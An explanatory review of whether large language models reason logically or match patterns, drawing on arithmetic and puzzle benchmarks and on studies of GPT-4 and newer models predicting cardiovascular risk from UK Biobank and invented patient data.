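# Do large language models reason logically or match patterns? Evidence from prediction tasks and its meaning for clinical use

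## What the dispute is about and how prediction tasks can test it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and people use them to answer questions, write software and interpret medical findings. Researchers disagree about how a model gets a hard question right. Some think it draws a conclusion from the evidence in the question. Others think it reproduces statistical patterns in its training text, and that the answer looks reasoned because the people who wrote the text were reasoning. A third group rejects the choice between these views, arguing that people do much of their own reasoning by matching patterns.

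The dispute matters in practice when, for example, a doctor enters a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking history and asks for the chance of a heart attack. If the model works from those values, its answer will fit even an unusual patient, but if it relies on resemblance to patients in its training text, it will give the answer for a typical patient in equally confident prose. Prediction tasks like this also make a good test because statistics provides a standard for combining the evidence, and the predictions can later be compared with the outcomes.

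### How a model produces an answer

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This process repeats until the answer is complete, whether the answer is a diagnosis or a poem.

The network's weights, usually billions of adjustable numbers, determine how it computes its output. During training, a program shows the network real text, checks how much probability it gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their working at length before answering.

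The training objective does not settle the dispute, because it determines which predictions score well but not how the network produces them. To predict the token after "48 plus 67 is", a network might recall a stored answer or do the addition. Only addition works for sums that have never been printed. This is why *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to phrases like "just autocomplete", which imply, without argument, that the model cannot go beyond its training data. But the objective does not guarantee that the network will learn a general method either. Where memorised text predicts well enough, training puts little pressure on the network to learn anything better.

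*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested how models trained only to predict text respond to small pieces of evidence, such as a remark about a speaker's taste in books before a statement of the speaker's favourite author. The study compared how far each model's probabilities moved with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, given the model's own other probabilities. The correlation was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion weights. All the models moved too little, typically by less than half the required amount. Training on text prediction alone can therefore produce behaviour that resembles weighing evidence.

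### Two meanings of "quantified"

Here, logical inference means deriving a conclusion from stated evidence by a rule that holds for any subject. Pattern matching means producing an answer because the input resembles training material, without applying a general rule. Either can produce a correct answer. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical LLMs, distinguishes the reasoning outcome (the conclusion) from reasoning behaviour (the logic that led to it), and criticises most evaluations for measuring only the outcome.

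The word "quantified" is also ambiguous. In formal logic it refers to the quantifiers "all", "some" and "none", as in the inference that if all patients on a drug need a blood test and Ms Lee is on the drug, then she needs a blood test. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, define their clinical inferences in this tradition. When Zhi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Logically Predict Myocardial Infarction?*, write that LLMs lack "robust and quantified logical reasoning capabilities", they mean numerical reasoning. This kind of inference produces a figure, such as a risk, by giving each piece of evidence its proper weight. It requires a different skill because a single counterexample disproves an "all" statement but not a claim about risk. For example, a healthy smoker of ninety does not show that smoking is harmless.

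### The weighted sum

The usual standard for combining evidence about a yes-or-no outcome is the formula behind logistic regression:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each x is a fact about the patient, and its coefficient b is the weight given to that fact. b₀ is the log-odds for a patient whose x values are all zero.

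Take an invented rule for heart attacks over ten years. Let b₀ be −3.0. Every decade of age above 50 adds 0.6, smoking adds 0.7, and every 10 points of systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) above 120 add 0.2. A smoker of 65 with a pressure of 150 then comes out at

−3.0 + (0.6 × 1.5) + (0.7 × 1) + (0.2 × 3) = −0.8

The odds are e to the power −0.8, or about 0.45, and the probability is 0.45 / 1.45, about 31%. Without smoking, the log-odds fall to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. For a patient of 50 with a blood pressure of 120, the same smoking coefficient of 0.7 raises the risk from about 5% to 9%. The coefficient doubles the odds for both patients, but it adds 13 percentage points to the first patient's risk and 4 to the second's. A model that has learned "smoking adds ten points" from its training text would get both risks wrong.

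Bayes' theorem has the same form. The log-odds after a finding equal the log-odds before it plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. When findings are independent of each other among sick people and among healthy people, the logarithms of their likelihood ratios can be added. When findings overlap, as obesity and high blood pressure do, adding these logarithms counts some evidence twice, and a fitted regression shrinks the coefficients to correct for this.

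The sum is a standard for comparison, not a law of nature. Smoking might matter more in the young, for example, which would require an extra term. An LLM doesn't need to contain this formula, but an experimenter can check whether its answers behave as if they came from one. If they do, changing the order of the facts should not change the answer, and neither should a fact with a coefficient of zero.

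### Ranking patients and stating their risk

Two measures of predictive quality are common, and a model can do very well on one and very badly on the other. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome. The following example uses five invented patients and two invented models.

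| Patient | Heart attack? | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 99% | 40% |
| 2 | Yes | 97% | 40% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 40% |
| 4 | No | 94% | 40% |
| 5 | No | 93% | 40% |

There are six ways to pair a patient who had a heart attack with one who did not. Model A gives the patient who had the heart attack the higher risk in all six pairs, so its AUROC is 1, the highest possible score. But its average prediction is nearly 96%, while only 40% of the patients had a heart attack. Patient 5, who did not have one, would have been told the risk was 93%. Model B predicts 40% for every patient, which matches the overall frequency. Every pair is therefore a tie, and ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.5.

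A respectable AUROC is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, and a model that merely counted alarming words in their descriptions could rank many of them correctly. Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome actually occurs.

### The view that models only match patterns

The two medical papers already named state this view in clinical terms. Zhi and colleagues inferred from LLMs' weak heart attack predictions that the models lack logical reasoning, and Jullien and colleagues concluded that LLMs often have clinical knowledge but lack the internal structure to apply it. The best-known general statement came from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they defined logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a *novel* goal, which rules out repeating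 steps from memory. They made templates from 100 questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers.

Across 25 models, accuracy mostly fell on the new versions, though the fall was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and adding clauses lowered it further still. The most striking test added an irrelevant remark to the question. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. In terms of the weighted sum, the models gave weight to a detail whose coefficient should have been zero. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and first showing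 a model eight worked versions of the same question mostly failed to restore it.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that lets each question have its own difficulty. Only 8 showed a significant change between the old and new versions, and for five of those the effect lost significance under all four alternative prompt formats. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder whether or not the models reason. These results remove support for the claim of a general decline, but they don't prove that the models were robust, because a test with only 100 original questions could easily miss a modest drop. The irrelevant remarks, such as the one about kiwis, remain the stronger evidence, and Długosz and colleagues did not retest them.

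Apple's next paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), caused more controversy. It tested models on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. On easy puzzles, models without a reasoning mode did as well as or better than models with one. On moderately hard puzzles, the reasoning mode helped. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for both, and near that point the models wrote shorter reasoning even though they were well short of their output limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

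Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that long Hanoi solutions reach the models' output limits, and that River Crossing, another of the puzzles, is impossible to solve with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. The models had scored zero on these impossible cases. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, accuracy was very high in a small number of trials.

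Shojaee and colleagues then removed the unsolvable river crossings and the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks, and kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with 8 disks, the first mistake came around move 40 of 255, well within any length limit, and that models already failed river crossings with three pairs, which take 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) found support for both sides in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, it still failed at around 8 disks. It also solved river crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle with very few solutions.

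The finding that survives is that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes during long procedures, even when they were given the procedure. This is a real defect, but it is weak evidence of pattern matching, because a person who fully understands the Tower of Hanoi may also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves. Passing Lawsen's test is likewise weak evidence of reasoning, because programs for the puzzle are common on the internet and a model could recall one. Far stronger models have since replaced all of these, so neither Apple paper can show what current models are unable to do.

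### The view that models carry out inference

On the opposing side, Agüera y Arcas (2022) answered the complaint that machine learning is "just statistics" by arguing in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". Defenders of this view now tend to claim, more specifically, that training on enough varied text makes general procedures the most efficient way to predict, and that networks therefore learn some. Imran and colleagues cautiously interpret their own result in a similar way, suggesting that larger models may learn coherent models of the world and that these may allow reasoning.

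The case is strongest for reasoning mode, and part of the argument rests on how the network computes. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a sum with ten terms may not fit into one pass. If the model writes down each intermediate result, later passes can read it back. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this extra memory eases known limits of the architecture, and Shojaee and colleagues' results on puzzles of medium difficulty show the benefit in practice. The argument leaves open whether a model uses the extra steps to apply a general rule or to string together fragments of workings it has seen.

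### The view that the contrast is false

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) offer a different reply in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, arguing that pattern matching should not be equated with shallowness because it can achieve so much. They replaced most or all of the content words in sentences with nonsense, and an LLM could recover "He dragged a spare chair" from "He dwushed a ghanc zawk".

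In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested the claim about people. They wrote 433 short everyday problems in 11 categories and gave them to 142 people and 46 LLMs. Each problem has a blank with two possible answers. Some problems ask for an outcome ("The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets…", warmer or colder), and others ask for the cause of a stated outcome. If people reason from an abstract model of the situation, irrelevant details should not affect their answers.

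Human accuracy averaged 0.71 but varied greatly with the content of the question. People did better when asked whether a distant city is still to the north after Ali turns around than when asked the same question about a painting. When Ali turned on the stove while *coffee* was on the table, 79% of answers correctly said the coffee would get colder. When the question was about *stew*, under 1% of answers were correct. Inattention alone does not explain the errors. In a second group of 70 people, a wrong answer raised the odds of getting the same question wrong again nearly fourfold. Models had trouble with the same kinds of questions. Across categories and question forms, the correlation between human accuracy and the answers of one mid-sized model, gemma-4-12b, was 0.89.

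Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They replaced a head's activity on one problem with its activity on a near-copy. In some copies the change altered the right answer (North became South), and in others it should not have mattered (a painting became a mountain). This let them sort heads into abstraction-sensitive and content-sensitive groups. Switching off content-sensitive heads quickly destroyed the resemblance to human answers, while switching off abstraction-sensitive heads did less harm than switching off heads at random.

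This is good evidence that people's everyday judgements lean on content, but it is weaker in other respects. Answers to some items may have a more ordinary explanation, since a reader who assumes that the writer mentioned the stove for a reason will say that the stew gets warmer. More importantly, the most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87, both well above the human average, because they avoided mistakes that people make. Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect these models' mechanisms, and they say that their results do not rule out abstract world models in LLMs or in people.

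People and models can also fail on opposite versions of the same problem. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, and the trick is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is to count the days. Nine LLMs, all without reasoning mode, averaged 84.9% correct on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while 100 human participants averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. The better the models could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more often they got the original right and the altered version wrong.

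That is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that people do the same. It fits a looser version of the claim, in which people and models both match patterns but have stored different ones. Few people, for example, have memorized thousands of riddles.

### What each view predicts

The three views become testable when an experimenter changes one thing about a problem and watches the answer.

| Change | Models only match patterns | Models carry out inference | People match patterns too |
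|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same facts | Answers shift, most of all where the wording is rare | Answers stay put | Answers shift, for people and models on similar items |
| More variables | Accuracy drops fast, and irrelevant facts do harm | Useful facts help and irrelevant ones have no effect, until the working gets too long | Accuracy drops for people as well, unless they use a formal method |
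| Evidence against the familiar answer | The familiar answer wins | The evidence wins | The familiar answer often wins, in people too |
| Room for written working | Little gain on unfamiliar problems | Large gain, especially on problems with many steps | Some gain, as with pen and paper |

The outer columns list nearly the same predictions about models, so only experiments with a human comparison group can distinguish between them. Most medical studies compare LLMs with other software, so they can't make that distinction.

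The row on added variables needs particular care because a longer problem usually has both more steps and more distractions. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) addresses this by separately varying the conditions that determine a logic puzzle's answer and those that only make the puzzle longer. It also requires a model that answers "yes, a solution exists" to produce one, since otherwise the model could score well by guessing yes too often.

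"Logical reasoning" and "pattern matching" are hard to separate. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that LLMs match fairly abstract reasoning steps as well as strings of words, and a pattern abstract enough to fit any content is a rule. The more useful question is therefore how widely a model's method applies before it fails, which experiments can measure.

### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

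Studies often compare an LLM with a trained baseline, a conventional statistical model (such as logistic regression) fitted to labelled data, which here means past patients with known outcomes. How to interpret the comparison depends on where the LLM's coefficients could have come from.

In zero-shot prediction, the LLM is given no labelled examples, so the weight it gives to age or smoking has to come from its earlier training. The baseline, by contrast, is fitted to data from hundreds or thousands of patients in the population being tested. If the LLM predicts less accurately than the baseline, it may have combined the evidence badly or combined it well using the wrong coefficients. An experimenter would have to put the coefficients in the prompt to test only how well the LLM combines evidence.

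In-context learning places labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The LLM has to work out the rule from those examples, so this is the closest test of what the two sides dispute, provided the examples were not in its training text.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of the task. This fits the model to data, much as one fits a logistic regression, and the result is in effect a very large trained baseline that takes text as input. Success shows that the network can represent the rule, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have inferred the rule without that training.

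A tool-using model writes a program or calls a calculator and reports the output. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools from their puzzles to see the model carry out the steps itself, while Lawsen's short program left the steps to software. The difference may not matter to a hospital, but it should matter to anyone studying inference, because a model with a data file can fit a logistic regression in a few lines of code, and its predictions will then be exactly as good as the regression's.

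## Predicting heart attacks from UK Biobank data: two studies with opposite conclusions

UK Biobank is a British research database of about half a million people, recruited between 2006 and 2010 at ages 40 to 69. It contains information on their health and habits, along with medical records from the years since. In 2024 two teams turned some of these records into text, gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4 without labelled examples, and compared its predictions with what later happened to the participants. Zhi and colleagues concluded that LLMs are weak at logical prediction and not ready for clinical use. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of GPT-4 for 10-year cardiovascular risk prediction*, concluded that GPT-4 performs about as well as the risk scores doctors already use.

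The two studies' measurements differ far less than their conclusions. GPT-4's AUROC was 0.69 in one study and 0.725 in the other. The conclusions differ mostly because of how each team chose its patients, how it asked the question, and what it compared GPT-4 with.

### A score from 0 to 10

Zhi and colleagues found that 655 of 482,310 UK Biobank participants (0.14%) had a heart attack within a year of joining. They drew 316 of these at random, along with 374 people who had no heart attack. They used a standard formula to choose samples large enough to estimate the error rates in each group to within five percentage points. The nearly even split does not distort the AUROC, because the AUROC does not depend on how common the outcome is.

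The team rewrote each record as a first-person statement. In one example, a 66-year-old white man reports chest pain when he walks uphill, high cholesterol, no history of smoking and a mother with heart disease. The team then prompted the model to rate his risk of a heart attack from 0 (no risk) to 10 (almost certain), and it returned a 7.

| Method | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.62 | 0.58–0.66 |
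| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.73 |
| Wilson equation (published 1998) | 0.73 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Jee equation (published 2014) | 0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.73–0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Decision tree | 0.79 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.76–0.83 |

The trained baselines in the last four rows clearly outperform GPT-4. The lead of the two published equations is less certain, because their intervals overlap with GPT-4's and the team may not have tested them on the same people. The team reported the Jee equation's accuracy as 0.581, with an interval from 0.579 to 0.583. An interval that narrow requires well over 100,000 people, not 690.

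The team also fine-tuned several smaller language models on the rest of the cohort, using the same kind of text. Llama, Mixtral and two medical models scored only 0.60 to 0.62, below GPT-4, which had no training on the task. The low scores probably reflect the training data more than the models, because only 339 heart attacks remained among hundreds of thousands of healthy people after the team set aside the test patients.

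### Facts disclosed in stages

Zhi and colleagues gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT each patient's details in a three-stage conversation and asked for a score at each stage. The models first received the patient's age, sex, symptoms and medical history, then information about smoking and drinking, and finally family history. They called this "chain of thought", a term that normally means a model writes out its working before it answers. GPT-4's AUROC was 0.61, 0.60 and 0.60 at the three stages, and ChatGPT's was 0.56, 0.56 and 0.58. The team argued that a logical reasoner would improve as the evidence accumulated, and took the flat results as a sign that the models lack logic.

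That argument depends on how much improvement was possible. Of the facts added later, smoking is the strongest candidate for improving the predictions, but it carried little information in this sample. Ranking people only by whether they were current, former or non-smokers gives an AUROC of about 0.56, calculated from the team's figures. The team did not report a logistic regression fitted at each stage, which would have shown how much a good method could gain from the added facts.

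In the only full conversation that the team published, the model gives a 59-year-old woman with very high cholesterol a score of 6. It lowers the score to 5 when told that she has never smoked and drinks moderately, then raises it back to 6 when told that her mother had heart disease. Both changes go in the right direction. One hand-picked case is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a model can revise its scores reasonably without much effect on the AUROC.

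The comparison between the last stage and the single prompt is more damaging. GPT-4 had the same facts in both, yet its AUROC was 0.60 at the last stage and 0.69 with the single prompt. A weighted sum gives the same total in any order, so GPT-4 was not applying one consistently. Perhaps it stayed too close to its first score, as a doctor might stay too close to a first impression. Whatever the cause, its answers depended on how the facts were presented, as the pattern-matching view predicts. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4 would have done better by working through all the facts in writing before giving a score.

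### A percentage over ten years

Han and colleagues used a more typical sample. They removed people with missing data, randomly selected 50,000 of the rest, and excluded those who had already had a heart attack or stroke. That left 47,468 people, of whom 3,136 (6.6%) had a heart attack or a stroke caused by a blocked artery within ten years.

The team gave GPT-4 12 facts about each patient: age, sex, diabetes, high blood pressure, smoking, four blood fats, two blood pressure readings and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height). They asked for only a ten-year risk as a percentage, so GPT-4 could not write out its reasoning. They repeated the prompt five times for each patient and averaged the answers.

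GPT-4's AUROC of 0.725 was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.728 of the Framingham score, which comes from a long-running American heart study. The ACC/AHA score, from two American heart associations, reached 0.733, a statistically significant but tiny lead. In a second cohort of 5,718 Koreans, all three scored lower by a similar amount, with GPT-4 at 0.664 and the other two at 0.675 and 0.674.

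The team then removed facts from the prompt. GPT-4 still reached 0.722 without the four blood fats, and 0.715 without the blood pressure readings and BMI. Han and colleagues interpreted this as robustness to missing data, which would be useful in a clinic, but it could equally mean that GPT-4 had barely used those facts. Ranking middle-aged people by heart risk depends heavily on age and sex. The people GPT-4 rated as high-risk had a median age of 63 and 65% were men, while those it rated as low-risk had a median age of 49 and 18% were men. Deciding between the two interpretations would require knowing how much worse a fitted equation performs without cholesterol.

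### Good ranking, inflated risks

Han and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by GPT-4's prediction and counted the events in each. Comparing the groups reveals a failure that the AUROC cannot detect.

| GPT-4's risk group | People | Median GPT-4 prediction | Median ACC/AHA prediction | Had an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 10%) | 15,910 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Moderate (10–20%) | 10,290 | 15.6% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
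| High (over 20%) | 21,268 | 27.3% | 12.1% | 11.2% |

In the high-risk group, the median predicted risk was 27.3%, but only 11.2% of people had an event. The mean is a better figure to compare with an event rate, and it must also have been too high, because everyone in this group had a predicted risk above 20%, nearly double the observed rate. The group included 45% of all participants. The ACC/AHA score's predictions were close to the observed rates in all three groups.

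On the log-odds scale, GPT-4's median predictions were too high by about 0.6 in the low-risk group, 1.3 in the moderate group and 1.1 in the high-risk group. Much of this error would be expected if the weights in the weighted sum were reasonable but the constant b₀ was too large. The constant depends on how common the disease is in the population, and the prompt didn't include that information. The Korean data fit this explanation. GPT-4's median prediction for the high-risk group there was 25.1%, similar to the British figure, but only 5.8% of the group had an event.

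The wording of the question may explain some of the excess, because "cardiovascular disease" covers more than heart attacks and strokes. But GPT-4's estimates also exceeded the Framingham score, which predicts a broader set of conditions too and had a median of 20.1% in GPT-4's high-risk group. A hospital with its own outcome data could correct an error in the constant without changing the ranking, but a patient who asks a chatbot gets the uncorrected estimate.

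### Why the verdicts differ

| | Zhi and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Heart attack | Heart attack or stroke |
| Time window | One year | Ten years |
| Sample | 316 people with the outcome, 374 without | 47,468 people, 3,136 with the outcome |
| Answer | Whole number from 0 to 10 | Average of five percentages |
| Main comparison | Models fitted to patient data | Published equations |

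The two studies reached opposite conclusions mainly because they compared GPT-4 with different models. Published equations scored about 0.73 in both studies, and GPT-4 came within 0.05 of them in both. Han and colleagues made only this comparison and reported near-equal performance. Zhi and colleagues also fitted new models to patient data, and these did better than both GPT-4 and the published equations. If doing worse than the new models showed that GPT-4 lacks logical reasoning, the same would be true of the Wilson equation, which is entirely a rule for combining evidence.

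The two questions also differed in clarity. Zhi and colleagues asked for the risk of a heart attack without naming a period, then checked the answer against a single year. Only 0.14% of the cohort had a heart attack in that year, so a model that took the scale literally and guessed the period correctly should have answered 0 for almost everyone, giving an AUROC close to 0.5. To do well, GPT-4 had to treat the scale as relative. The other study asked for a ten-year percentage, which is common in medical writing, so GPT-4's training data would have included many examples.

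Whole-number scores also create ties, which tend to lower the AUROC, though probably only modestly. If a continuous score has an AUROC of 0.73 and follows a bell curve in each group, sorting it into four well-chosen grades lowers the AUROC to about 0.71, and sorting it into two lowers it to about 0.67. The size of the drop depends on how many of the 11 available scores GPT-4 used, which the team did not report.

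How the studies defined heart attacks raises a further doubt. Hospitals record diagnoses with standard codes, and Zhi and colleagues listed two for heart attacks, I22 and 412. These stand for a repeat heart attack and an old one, while a first heart attack normally has the code I21. Either the paper omits a code or the study predicted something other than first heart attacks. Han and colleagues included I21 but also codes for chronic heart disease, so their outcome covered more than heart attacks.

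### Cues in the choice of patients

The trained baselines may also have had an advantage unavailable to any model that wasn't trained on the same data. Zhi and colleagues did not examine this possibility, so the argument below is an inference from their published table of patient characteristics.

The table lists none of the 316 people with heart attacks as obese, compared with 24 of the 374 others. This cannot be right, because the heart attack group had a median BMI of 28.4, and the spread of values implies that roughly a quarter of them were above 30, the usual threshold for obesity. A model fitted to these data would learn that obesity rules out a heart attack. GPT-4 could not detect this pattern, and its prompts apparently described every heart attack patient as not obese. In the published conversation, GPT-4 cited the absence of obesity as a reason for a lower score. It may therefore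 have lost accuracy by applying correct medical knowledge to incorrect data.

But this flaw is too small to explain the whole gap. The 24 obese people make up 6.4% of those without heart attacks. If a model has an AUROC of 0.75 for everyone else and ranks these 24 perfectly, its overall AUROC rises to only about 0.77. That is a gain of about 0.02, while GPT-4 trailed the baselines by 0.07 to 0.10.

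Symptoms are another possible cue. The team kept people with heart attacks only if they had reported at least one typical symptom in the year before, but did not require this of the others. This would make symptoms look more predictive than they are. At most 111 of the 316 heart attack patients had any of the three symptoms in the table (two kinds of chest pain, and shortness of breath), so the team must have used a longer list if it applied the rule as written. GPT-4 also saw symptoms in its prompts and presumably took chest pain as a warning, but only the baselines could learn how strongly the selection had tied symptoms to the outcome. If they had seen the complete list, they should have separated the two groups much better than they did.

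Medication data seem to be missing for men. The percentages imply that the team had data for 88 of the people with heart attacks and 199 of the others, which almost exactly matches the number of women in each group. Men made up 72% of the heart attack group, so this gap would have made prediction harder for every method.

Selection therefore probably widened the baselines' lead, though nobody can calculate by how much without the data. Much of the rest may simply come from fitting the baselines to local data. For example, median total cholesterol was slightly lower in the people who had heart attacks (5.71 against 5.82), perhaps because more of them took cholesterol-lowering drugs. A fitted model can learn that high cholesterol is not a warning sign in this group, whereas GPT-4, working from general medical knowledge, would treat it as one. To that extent, the gap is weak evidence about whether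 GPT-4 can combine evidence.

### Weighing evidence or recalling an equation

If GPT-4 ranks patients nearly as well as the ACC/AHA equation, it might have memorised the equation. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between GPT-4's predictions and the ACC/AHA scores. They acknowledged that they could not rule out memorisation, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data.

That correlation is weaker evidence of recall than it looks, because any reasonable method that raises risk with age, smoking and blood pressure will broadly agree with any other. The Framingham and ACC/AHA scores use different equations, yet they had a correlation of 0.96 with each other. GPT-4's predictions matched either score less closely than the two scores matched each other. In the high-risk group, its predictions were more than twice as high as the ACC/AHA scores, so it was not carrying out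 the ACC/AHA calculation accurately.

A follow-up study, *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much weight LLMs give each risk factor. The researchers invented 20,000 patients with random values for 20 risk factors and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for each patient's ten-year risk, ten times per patient. They then fitted a simple weighted sum of the risk factors to the answers. The sum accounted for 68% to 88% of the variation in the answers, depending on the model. To a large extent, the models behaved as if they were adding up weighted evidence.

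| Change in the patient | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years older | +7.8 | +6.3 | +6.2 |
| Diabetes | +14.6 | +8.3 | +4.9 |
| Current smoker | +5.4 | +6.1 | +2.6 |
| Chronic kidney disease | +12.4 | +5.0 | +5.3 |
| Irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation) | +7.0 | +7.6 | +7.0 |
| Systolic blood pressure 10 points higher | +0.8 | +1.0 | +1.2 |

The figures are percentage points of risk. All three models gave substantial weight to kidney disease and atrial fibrillation, which are not in the ACC/AHA or Framingham equations, so the models cannot have relied only on those equations. They could still have learned the weights from other sources, since some calculators, including Britain's QRISK3, use both conditions.

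Han and colleagues then applied the three fitted sums to 357,113 real UK Biobank participants. They measured ranking with the C-index, which is similar to the AUROC but also accounts for when events happen. The sums scored 0.736 for GPT-4, 0.740 for Claude and 0.732 for Gemini, all slightly above the ACC/AHA equation's 0.726. The models' rankings were almost equally good even though their weights for diabetes differed by a factor of three, so good ranking is weak evidence that a model has the right weights. The average predictions differed more, at 13.7%, 11.8% and 7.9%, against an observed rate of 6.4%.

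These scores measure the fitted sums, not the LLMs, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next and cluster around particular values. The sums also can't describe exactly what the LLMs do. They add the same number of percentage points for smoking whatever the patient's other risks, a mistake that a log-odds formula avoids. For a healthy, non-smoking woman of 45 with ordinary test results, the GPT-4 sum gives a risk of about minus 7%. The researchers chose this straight-line form for its simplicity, so it does not show that the LLMs make the same mistake. Some of the variation that the sums don't explain may come from an LLM adjusting the effect of one fact in light of another.

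The same study includes a better test of recall, based on kidney function. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The standard 2009 equation raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients. Researchers have since rejected this adjustment, and a 2021 version drops it. Han and colleagues gave data for 20,000 invented patients to GPT-4, which raised the estimates for Black patients by 15.3%. This is so close to 15.9% that GPT-4 had very probably learned the adjustment from text about the equation. Claude raised the estimates by 22.7% and Gemini by only 0.8%.

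Even here, GPT-4 did not reproduce the whole equation. Its average estimate was 111.7, while the 2009 equation gave 97.4 for the same patients. GPT-4 seems to have learned in training roughly how much each fact matters, without storing the exact formula or being able to run it. It combined these weights approximately with the facts in the prompt, so it was neither purely recalling an equation nor inferring a result from stated evidence by a known rule.

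Three sharper tests are possible, but neither of the 2024 studies ran any of them. An experimenter could choose patients for whom published equations disagree and check whether the LLM's predictions consistently match one of the equations. The prompt could also state an invented rule with unfamiliar weights, so that a recalled equation would give the wrong answer. Finally, an experimenter could change only a patient's smoking status at many levels of background risk and check whether the increase in predicted risk, in percentage points, varies as a log-odds formula requires.

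### Later studies with newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and far stronger models have replaced it. The later studies test some of these, but on small or invented samples.

In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A cardiologist wrote 30 short sets of notes about invented patients, in Portuguese and English. The models had to find the risk factors in the notes, calculate a European risk score called SCORE2 where it applied, and place each patient in one of three risk categories. Three senior cardiologists set the correct categories. The tests ran between August and October 2025, according to *Benchmarking large language models for cardiovascular risk stratification using clinical vignettes*, the supplement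 to an earlier version of the study.

This set-up comes close to separating the steps of the task. All the models found the standard risk factors almost perfectly. But the prompt did not contain the SCORE2 formula, so the models had to recall it from training, and their average errors ranged from 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Most models gave scores that were too low, the opposite of GPT-4's error in UK Biobank. Some often gave no score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest average error but gave a score in only 18 of the 40 cases where it should have.

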